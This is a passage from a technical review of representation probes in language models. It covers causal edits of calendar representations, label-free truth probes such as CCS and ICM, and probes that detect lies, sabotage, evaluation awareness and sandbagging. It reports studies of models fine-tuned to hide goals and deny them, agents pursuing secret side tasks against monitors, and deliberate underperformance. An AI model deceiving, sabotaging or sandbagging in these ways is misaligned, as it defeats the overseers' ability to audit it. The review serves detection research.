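The damage was fairly specific, however. Accuracy on 160 addition and counting questions stayed at 100% after the same deletion, so the model doesn't need the subspace to produce numbers in general. On 80 questions about what remains after removing some items, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. The amount removed doesn't explain the collapse on its own. The DAS subspace held 19% of the activation's length, against 4% for a random subspace and 3% for the probe's, but the 50 autoencoder features held 58% and deleting them did much less damage.

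It's less clear what the subspace contains. Its directions were most similar to the embeddings of month names and their numerals, but the autoencoder features closest to it responded to forms of the verb "to be". The subspace might contain the dates, the duration, or something about how the questions are worded. Patching could help distinguish these, because replacing the component in the subspace with one from a question with a different answer should produce that answer only if the subspace contains the duration.

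The comparison with the probe has two weaknesses. The researchers fitted the probe to the day of the year and the DAS variant to the answer, which is a duration, so the two may differ because they target different quantities. The appendix also describes a deletion at a single position, apparently the one just before the answer. If the researchers deleted the probe's subspace only there, later layers could still read the dates from the tokens where they appear, so the lack of effect would be unsurprising.

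The experiment is still good evidence that a near-perfect probe can read directions the model doesn't need at that point, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes durations in the DAS subspace.

### Moving a day around the ring

Engels and colleagues obtained positive results with a different edit. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and changed the activation at the token for the starting day. They first fitted a sine-cosine probe to five principal components of the activations. They then replaced the probe's output with the exact point on the circle for another day, and set everything outside the probe's plane to its average over all the prompts. After this edit, the position in the plane was the only information at that token about which day to start from.

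They made 294 edits by trying every other starting day for each of the 49 weekday questions, and 1,584 by trying every other starting month for each of the 144 month questions. For each edit, they compared the logits (the scores a model gives tokens before converting them into probabilities) of the original and new answers. In the early layers, the edit had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one for the new day or month. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting value to the final token.

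The ring edit usually worked better than patching all five principal components. The comparison is biased towards the ring edit, because patching the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other traces of the old day.

Engels and colleagues also moved activations off the ring. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at distances of up to twice the ring's radius from the centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which suggests that it determines the day from the point's direction rather than its exact location.

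These edits show that the plane can carry information about the starting day that the model uses in its answer. They don't fully show that the order of the days around the circle matters, because seven unrelated clusters could pass the main test. If the seven average activations were equally far apart, a probe that fitted the circle exactly would still put each edited activation closest to the intended day's average, whichever of the 360 possible orders it used. Repeating the edits with scrambled orders would show how much of the effect depends on the real order.

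### Steering along a curve

Modell steered Llama 2 7B along the curve for release years that the Manifold Probe had fitted to labelled songs, films and books. For a target year z, he added 100·φ̂(z) to the activation at the last token of a title, where φ̂(z) is the year's point on a three-dimensional version of the curve. He then recorded the years the model gave when completing a prompt about the work's release. He tested 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, at every combination of layer and target year.

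The edits made years near the target more likely. They worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, became much weaker after layer 15, and had no effect from layer 20 on. The success rate also varied a lot with the target year. The model was still about as likely to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s, so the edits mostly didn't disrupt its answers.

By the paper's definitions, though, φ̂(z) is already the shift that the probe attributes to the year, so the edit made that shift 100 times too large. The edit followed the manifold's directions but went far outside its normal range. The experiment compared steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with steering along the single direction that best predicts the year, so it can't show whether the curve's bends contribute anything.

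Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of work by Wurgaft and colleagues, compares moving activations along a curve with moving them in a straight line. The researchers fitted a closed curve through the seven weekday clusters in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along the curve from Monday to Friday shifted the model's preferred answer through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in order. Moving the activation in a straight line made some words that aren't weekdays more likely.

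If the weekdays are evenly spaced on a ring, the straight line from Monday to Friday passes about a fifth of the radius from the centre, where no weekday's activation normally lies. Leaving the normal range therefore plausibly causes the unwanted words.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, fitting a curve to the model's output probabilities and searching for edits to the activation that would move the output along it. These edits traced a path similar in shape to the ring. The researchers found related structure for months, letters and ages, but the summary gives no effect sizes, so one can't tell how much better the curved path is.

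### Adding months in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* argues that Llama 3.1 8B does month arithmetic by adding numbers, rather than by rotating from a point on the month ring. To find six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. The paper supports this with standard DAS, which swaps values between prompts.

Just before the second half of layer 18, the swaps could change the starting value or the number of steps with over 95% accuracy for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that half, accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points for swaps of the starting month and reached 100% for swaps of the answer. Ordinary addition showed the same pattern, so the model seems to combine the two inputs at this point in all four tasks.

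A sine-cosine probe found a ring for the starting value at that value's own token throughout the network. At the final token, where layer 18 combines the inputs, the probe couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, so the rings aren't where this calculation would require them.

The most direct evidence comes from patching between tasks. When the researchers copied the component for a sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model often answered February. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying the component for "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. More than 60% of these patches gave the expected sum or the sum plus 100, and none produced a month.

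The patches also distinguished sums such as 9 and 21, which both mean September and would fall at the same point on a ring with a period of 12. Even when the model gave the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", 63% of patches revealed the correct sum.

In the same paper, sine-cosine probes trained on addition alone, for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, gave directions that could steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only at ten times the normal radius. These directions may therefore have limited influence at ordinary strength.

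These results revise one claim by Engels and colleagues, that the weekday and month rings are the basic units models use to do modular addition. The rings still exist, and moving the starting day around its ring can still change the answer, because the ring can supply the starting day to an addition that happens elsewhere. The revision applies directly only to Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral may work differently.

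Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether improving the base-10 representation would improve the answers. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 36.3% of their 1,074 month questions, which had intervals of up to 95 months. They trained a small set of added weights to move the representations of the starting month and the interval at layer 18 closer to ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from training on the correct answers.

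However, copying the improved coordinates back into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, no better than with a random subspace of the same size. The base-10 circles may well be part of the mechanism, but training also changed something the model needed outside the planes that the probes read.

### Whether label-free discovery helps

In the experiment that gives the best evidence for a causal advantage, the label-free plane had a slightly weaker effect than an ordinary probe's plane at its own layer. Engels and colleagues compared two planes at layer 8 of Mistral, one from the weekday cluster in a sparse autoencoder and the other from a probe fitted to the principal components of the weekday prompts. They used each plane to edit the starting day and measured the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The autoencoder's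 plane scored −2.01 and the probe's scored −2.58.

At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.32, while the ordinary probe's plane scored 0.029, essentially no effect. A likely reason is that the autoencoder learned from more than a billion tokens of ordinary text, while the probe could depend on details of 49 similar prompts at one layer. But both methods used weekday labels to fit the final sine and cosine, and the researchers had recognised the autoencoder's plane by its ring of days. The results also come from only one task in one model.

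Todd and colleagues made a less direct comparison. Copying the 16 directions in which the original and retrained models differed most recovered most of the improvement, while copying the planes found with labelled probes recovered almost none. Choosing the directions by size didn't require labels, although the retraining did. In the date experiment, deleting the largest principal components also did more harm than deleting the probe's subspace. But large components encode many things at once, so this doesn't show that they isolate the date.

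A label-free search may therefore find planes that transfer better between layers, but no experiment here shows that it is generally more reliable than a supervised probe at finding what a network uses. The largest effect in the date experiment came from DAS, which the researchers fitted directly to the model's answers.

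## Probes for truth and belief trained without labels

Researchers can look up the true values of dates, headings and character counts, but they can't always look up whether a statement is true. People may not know the answer or may be wrong about it, and a supervised probe fitted to their judgements may learn to predict those judgements instead of what the network represents as true. This is a better reason than convenience to train probes for truth without labels. Truth also looks like an easy case, because a statement is either true or false.

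### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS replaces labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. The method has five steps.

1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of them is true, but the fit doesn't use which.
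2. Run both through the frozen model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the final word.
4. Convert each normalised activation x into a probability of being true, p = σ(θ·x + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement, choose θ and b to minimise the average over all questions of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
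5. Average the two estimates that the answer is yes, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], and answer yes if the result is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always returning 0.5, so the second term, confidence, requires one of the two to be close to 0. The table shows the loss calculation for a single question.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Answer |
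|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Yes (0.75) |
| The same probe, reversed | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No (0.25) |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| Certain of yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Certain of no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The last two rows show that the loss doesn't determine which end of the axis means "true", just as a ring found without labels doesn't determine its own direction. The second row has a lower loss than the first only because the confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. This creates a slight bias towards low outputs that has nothing to do with truth.

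To decide which end of the probe's axis means "true", Burns and colleagues scored both options on the test set and kept the better one. This uses labels for only one choice, but it slightly inflates accuracy. On 400 test questions, a probe that guessed at random would average about 52% instead of 50%. They also describe a method that in principle needs no labels. If two statements fall at opposite ends of the axis, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The end where that statement falls is therefore the "false" end. This works only if the probe also classifies compound statements correctly. A small labelled sample is also enough to choose the end. If a probe separates 70% of questions correctly, a majority vote over 25 labelled ones picks the right end about 98% of the time.

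Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers. Averaged over five models, it was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a supervised probe. They also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. In one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed able to find the right answer in the model's representations even when the model gave a wrong one, but the unusual prompt format may have caused the drop, since correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect on the models.

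Another of their results suggests that the consistency and confidence terms in the loss matter little. They took the difference between the two normalised activations for each question, ran PCA on these differences, and split the questions by the sign of the first component. This method uses neither term, yet it was 70.1% accurate. Most of the success therefore seems to come from pairing the statements, because subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what they share and leaves truth as one of the largest remaining differences.

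### Other features that satisfy the loss

That explanation implies that CCS should fail when some other difference is larger. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the CCS loss can't prevent this and produced such failures.

The proof works because each term of the loss depends on only one question, so nothing links the answers to different questions. Let h be 1 if a question has some property, such as mentioning an animal, and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − h]² = 0 and a confidence term of min(h, 1 − h)² = 0. Its total loss is therefore zero, even though it answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal.

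A second theorem shows that any trained probe can be altered to give any pattern of answers at the same loss. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for a question reverses its answer, and this can be done for any selection of questions. The loss stays the same if the confidence term also rewards probabilities near 1, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made for the theorem and their experiments.

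As they point out, these probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe may not be able to express them. For a linear probe to do so, the network has to represent a combination of the property h and the final word, with "Yes" after an animal question on the same side as "No" after any other question. Representing h alone is not enough. If mentioning an animal adds the same vector to both activations in a pair, it moves p⁺ and p⁻ in the same direction, which the consistency term penalises. Only experiments can show whether networks contain such combinations.

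In the simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Label-free methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. PCA and a clustering method instead separated the prompts by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

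A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice before asking for the sentiment of the review. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion, not the review's sentiment. The network would plausibly represent the necessary combination here, since it only has to register whether the final word matches Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the probes may be reading this match and not a representation of Alice's beliefs.

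The activations still contained information about the review's sentiment. A plot of their first three principal components showed two large groups for Alice's opinion, each with smaller groups for the sentiment. A supervised probe also did well, but its reported accuracy is on its own training data, which makes it weaker evidence.

In a third experiment, the prompt's worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt did not state her opinion on the text to be classified. Nearly half of the CCS runs matched her answers, wrong for companies and right for other topics, but PCA and clustering mostly remained accurate. T5-FLAN-XXL, a smaller model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant. When prompts stated Alice's view directly, they had to repeat it several times to have a clear effect on this model.

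### Replies to the objection

One reply is that a model may have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and then work out which one represents the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could produce its own feature.

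Adding logical constraints would help with the simplest distractions. A probe that had to respect "and" and "or" across statements couldn't treat the word "Banana" as truth, because the word doesn't follow those rules. But a coherent character's beliefs obey the same logic as the model's own, so adding constraints wouldn't separate the two.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing the distraction instead. The method groups the paired activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", subtracting each cluster's mean removes the difference between them, much as the original normalisation removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". This depends on the clusters capturing the distraction and not truth.

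### The 2026 tests

The experiments with Alice and "Banana" used older models and obvious insertions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The three challenges are features more prominent than truth, training sets with few examples of one kind, and questions with no correct answer. The two hopes are that combining many probes, or adding labels from an easier task, will make the methods more reliable.

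| Method | How it scores a statement | True answers used in fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | The model's preference between two answer words | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The same, after examples with the model's own earlier answers | None |
| Random probe | A direction drawn at random | None |
| CCS or PCA | A direction fitted to paired statements | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A direction fitted to statements about which number is larger | Easy task |
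| CCS with an easy task | A direction that minimises both losses | Easy task |
| Ensemble | A weighted sum of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | None, or easy task |
| Supervised probe | A direction fitted to the task itself | All training examples |

The random and supervised probes provide a floor and a ceiling for judging label-free methods. If truth varies strongly in the activations, even a random direction will pick up some of it, and choosing the better sign raises its score further. The ceiling matters because a label-free method can't be faulted for missing something the model doesn't represent, and an 8-billion-parameter model may well not represent whether a politician's claim is true.

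The CCS and PCA probes aren't strictly label-free. Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose each probe's sign, and took activations from the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems. Both choices favour these probes, so they can't have caused the failures.

For the first challenge, the researchers used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and asked which of two solutions was correct. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and changing its tense changed most by less than 2. Cluster-norm gave no appreciable improvement when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

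Another dataset contained political claims, and the prompt asked either whether a claim was factually correct or whether it was left-wing. Even when the prompt asked about facts, every method except the ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. When the prompt asked whether a news-site comment was sexually explicit, the answers matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, except with the bootstrapped prompt.

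The second challenge concerns rare events. Suppose that truth adds a vector t to the activation of a true statement and −t to that of a false one. If a share y of the claims in the training set is correct, the variance due to truth after normalisation is 4y(1 − y) times what it would be in a balanced set. This is 4% when 99% of the claims are correct, and zero when all of them are. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse on maths solutions when all the training examples were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, they did as well as on balanced data, or better. The calculation gives zero variance in both cases, so something else must be involved.

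A more practical test measured how well the methods could spot malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. The easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model did best, with an AUROC of 0.87. The same probe reached 0.67 on the smaller model, and no other method exceeded 0.75 on either model. Some of these scores may reflect which model wrote the commands, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

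For the third challenge, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions middling scores. They measured this with

½Var(G)/Var(X),

where G is the set of scores on maths and X an equal mixture of the maths and political scores. The ratio is 0.5 if the two sets have the same distribution, and approaches 1 if the political scores all lie at the average of the maths scores. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some separated right from wrong maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. CCS had a different problem, because it mainly separated maths from politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such a mixture is unrealistic.

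Both kinds of ensemble helped in some tests but not in others. The unlabelled ensembles reverse any probe that disagrees with the majority, so if most of the probes follow the professor, the ensemble does too. The other ensembles give more weight to probes with a higher AUROC on the easy task, so a probe that scores 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at chance. This favours probes that detect truth in simple statements about numbers, but those probes may not detect it in harder material. In real use, researchers would have no labels to check whether an ensemble had helped.

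### Inferring labels instead of fitting a direction

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), introduced by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, links the questions that CCS treats separately. It searches for a complete set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ is

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I,

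where P is the model's probability for the label, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two.

The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. It keeps a change that raises U and sometimes keeps one that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

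The table compares accuracy on held-out examples. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two assistant responses. The last column gives accuracy after fine-tuning on correct answers or, for Alpaca, on one person's judgement per example.

| Benchmark | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
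| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The CCS figures come from the best layer and the better of the two directions for each benchmark. Both choices used the true answers, so a strictly label-free CCS probe could only have done as well or worse. But the comparison also favours ICM, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, while CCS fits a single direction in a frozen model. Fitting a linear probe to ICM's inferred labels would show how much of the gap comes from the labels. It would also give a direction in activation space, which ICM doesn't provide.

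Wen and colleagues present mutual prediction as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues. Mutual prediction removes the freedom that the second theorem relies on, because reversing one label makes the others harder to predict. It also helps determine the sign, because the model has already learned what "True" and "False" mean. For example, the model should give "True" a higher probability than "False" as the label for "honesty is more harmless than lying".

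Mutual prediction can also favor labels that track something other than truth, though. If every label followed the professor's opinion, the model could predict each one from the others just as well. Wen and colleagues found a related limit when they tested ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't include that rule. Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM, but they tested a bootstrapped prompt, a related method that needs less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels in earlier work. It too labelled political claims by their leaning when asked about facts, and it was overconfident about political opinions.

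### Labels built into the examples

Some methods don't need labels for individual answers, but researchers build the distinction into the data. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) wrote matched safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and fitted an ordinary CCS probe, which gives four scores per pair. The loss doesn't use the safe and harmful labels, but the researchers chose the contrast in advance.

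They then checked whether the four scores fit together. With p⁺ and p⁻ for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ for the harmful one, the contradiction index is

p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻.

The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Scores of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89, in that order, give an index of 0.17, while a probe that always returns 0.5 gives 0.5. A second measure, polar consistency, compares p⁺ with q⁻ and p⁻ with q⁺, and is negative if the preference for the safe statement reverses between "Yes" and "No". It is close to 0 both for a probe that separates the statements perfectly and for one that always returns 0.5, so it needs to be read together with the contradiction index.

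Some pairs differed only by the word "not", which Sadiekh and colleagues replaced with the meaningless string "ttt" as a control. The scores got worse for models that had separated safe from harmful statements well, which suggests that the probes depended on the negation and not just on an extra word. The control doesn't show that the probes detect belief, because harmful statements tend to be hostile and a probe for tone could separate many of the pairs with consistent scores.

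Grammaticality probes trained on synthetic errors are closer to full supervision. One can treat ordinary sentences as correct, damage copies of them by a rule such as swapping two words, and train a supervised probe to tell the two apart. The labels come from the rule, so nobody has to judge the sentences, and they determine which sign of the probe's output means "grammatical". But the probe may learn to detect side effects of the rule, such as improbable word pairs, so it needs testing on errors that people make and on grammatical sentences with unusual wording.

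## Which behaviours each kind of probe detects

Supervised probes are suited to detecting behaviours that researchers already know to look for. To train a detector for lying, for example, researchers first have to decide that lying matters and collect examples of it. Nobody would have thought to collect examples of a model wrongly guessing that its user's first language is Russian, which one unfinished version of Claude did. Sparse autoencoders, and newer methods that describe activations in words, are mainly useful for discovering such unexpected behaviours.

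### Lies and sabotage

Training a lie detector requires examples in which a model states something it believes to be false, but it is hard to establish what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this problem by training on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. The dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a falsehood. In about three quarters of the transcripts, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant says yes or no. Whether "yes" is a lie depends on whether the earlier answer was accurate, so a probe can't succeed by looking for a particular word.

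The comparison covered four kinds of probe, all reading activations from six layers. The simplest fits a separate logistic regression to each layer at one token and averages their outputs. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. Another, called EFC, uses averages and covariances of compressed activations over many tokens.

The hardest test for these probes involved AI agents doing computing tasks with tools. The researchers also instructed some of the agents to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". As in CCS, the subtraction cancels much of what the two scores have in common, but the researchers trained these probes with labels.

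On the SHADE-Arena set of tasks, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language models that monitored only the agents' actions. On another set, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the open model Qwen3.5-397B, EFC caught a larger share of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model, by 25 to 28 percentage points. These monitors didn't have access to the agents' private reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes would beat a monitor that did.

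False alarms also accumulate over a long run. At a 1% false-positive rate per step, an honest agent taking 50 steps would set off at least one false alarm about 40% of the time if errors were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold for this 1% rate using the honest steps in the test data, which would not be available in advance in real use. On BashArena, where runs are long, they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to limit false positives.

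The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. Making the probes more flexible helped less. On most of the larger models, all four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of each other, but on Kimi K3 the axial and EFC probes scored 0.98 and the averaged linear probe scored 0.89.

### When the replies are identical

A probe might detect lies just by picking up on suspicious wording. Testing it on honest and deceptive replies with identical wording can rule this out. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes on 306 true facts, each cut off before the end. The model read these after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probes used only activations from the unfinished fact, which was the same under both instructions.

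The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992 on AI Liar, a set of 27 scenarios. Each scenario has two versions with the same question and reply, but different background information makes the reply honest in one and deceptive in the other. On Roleplaying, where the background stays the same and the reply changes, the best probe reached only 0.706.

The first result shows that the probe wasn't relying on the words of the reply. But activations at the reply also carry information from earlier text, and the background differed between the two versions. So the probe may have detected a situation that called for deception, which is also what distinguished its training examples. The weaker result on Roleplaying is consistent with this explanation. Model size may matter too, since Bajwa and Poesio note that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter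 Llama model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues made the test harder by removing the difference in background. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two versions can deny the same goal in transcripts with the same structure, one lying and the other telling the truth. In one such comparison, the axial probe distinguished the lies from the truthful denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate.

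Fine-tuning leaves other differences between two models that a probe might exploit, so the researchers also compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. These scores may be too high, because the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor flagged after reading the model's reasoning, and only the honest denials that it didn't flag. They hid the reasoning from the probe, but this selection still favours clear cases.

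The mathematics model may have scored low because the probe missed its lies, or because the model didn't believe it had the goal when asked. The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. A similar question came up with a model that promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally for free users. The probe detected its denials to business customers almost perfectly, but caught only 2% of its denials to free users at a 2% false-positive rate. If the model takes on a different persona for each kind of customer, the persona for free users may not "know" about the goal. The probe would then be right about that persona's belief but wouldn't help an auditor using a free account.

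A much simpler method that needed no labels worked about as well on the eight models. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". Although the models would deny their goals, these probabilities still revealed untruthful responses, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe.

The probes also detected when models developed in China gave false answers about politically sensitive topics. All four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. This test used only answers that another language model had judged clearly truthful or clearly false, so it doesn't show how the probes handle evasive or partly true answers.

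### High stakes and sycophancy

Bajwa and Poesio tested two other behaviours in the same way. Their probes for high-stakes situations, trained on short artificial prompts, reached AUROCs of 0.885 to 0.996 on new prompts of the same kind. On real conversations, every probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the highest was 0.774.

For sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on topics used in training and 0.879 on arithmetic, which used the same template. In the training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agreed with a user who was right. A probe that perfectly detected agreement, but not whether the user was right, would rank sycophantic replies above the other 71% and tie on these 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic questions have the same mix, 0.879 is only slightly better. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they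 didn't test whether their probes distinguish sycophancy from genuine agreement.

The best way to combine tokens depended on where in the text the evidence was. Averaging over all the tokens worked best for detecting stakes in real conversations, because the stakes depend on the whole situation. Using only the last token worked best for detecting sycophancy, because the replies differed mainly in their final words. A poor score may therefore mean that the researcher read the wrong tokens.

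### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model that can detect it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this awareness in Llama 3.3 70B. They calculated the difference between average activations in contrasting contexts, such as after the model answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it was being evaluated. They did this for six training sets at each of 80 layers, producing 480 probes.

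For each training set, the probe came from the layer that worked best on a benchmark that measures whether models can distinguish testing from deployment. The six probes had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.829 on that benchmark, which are somewhat inflated because the layers were chosen using the same data. One probe scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. The probe therefore detected more than these two cues, though it could still have relied on other features of how tests are written. Deployment prompts with benchmark-style mathematics questions also scored as tests.

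The probe classified 94% of prompts from a sandbagging evaluation and 81% of Roleplaying prompts as tests, but only 37% of AI Liar prompts. Researchers use sets like these to study deception. The results suggest that many of these prompts resemble tests in a way that the model represents. Models may also recognise many deception tests as artificial, but that conclusion is less certain.

Sandbagging means concealing one's abilities during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team secretly train models to underperform and another try to identify them. Deception probes gave consistently high scores to one of the two sandbagging models, gave no usable signal on the other, and raised false alarms on benign models. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on their correct warning about the first. The game included too few models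 to give a reliable error rate, but it shows that a probe trained on simple honest and dishonest statements doesn't dependably detect sandbagging.

### How many examples are enough

Misbehaviour may be rare in well-trained models, leaving researchers with thousands of ordinary transcripts and only a few bad ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) simulated this on two tasks, detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes were trained on one to ten positive examples, with either as many negative examples or far more.

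For the five best kinds of probe, training with extra negative examples instead of a balanced set raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam (1,750 negative examples) and 0.055 for dishonesty (340 negative examples). With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains shrank to 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty. A plausible explanation is that the probe learns from negative examples which variations to ignore, and this matters most when it has few positive examples.

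A moderate number of artificial positive examples also helped. Doubling the number of spam examples with emails generated by a language model raised the AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Making the set 10 or 20 times larger made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the style of the generated emails.

These experiments suggest that a handful of positive examples can be enough to train a useful probe, but they don't establish a number that works in general. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and for dishonesty the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when it wasn't under pressure. The test sets were also half positive. If one transcript in a thousand is dishonest, a probe that catches 90% of the dishonest ones with a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 11 false alarms for each one it catches.

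### Using the same probe on a new model

Developers replace models often, so reusing a probe would save them from collecting labels again. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was an instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

The direction separating safe from unsafe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. Even so, AUROCs that started between 0.878 and 0.931 changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. To compare this with the rotation, Tsatsos converted AUROC into the separation d′ between two bell curves of equal width, using

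AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

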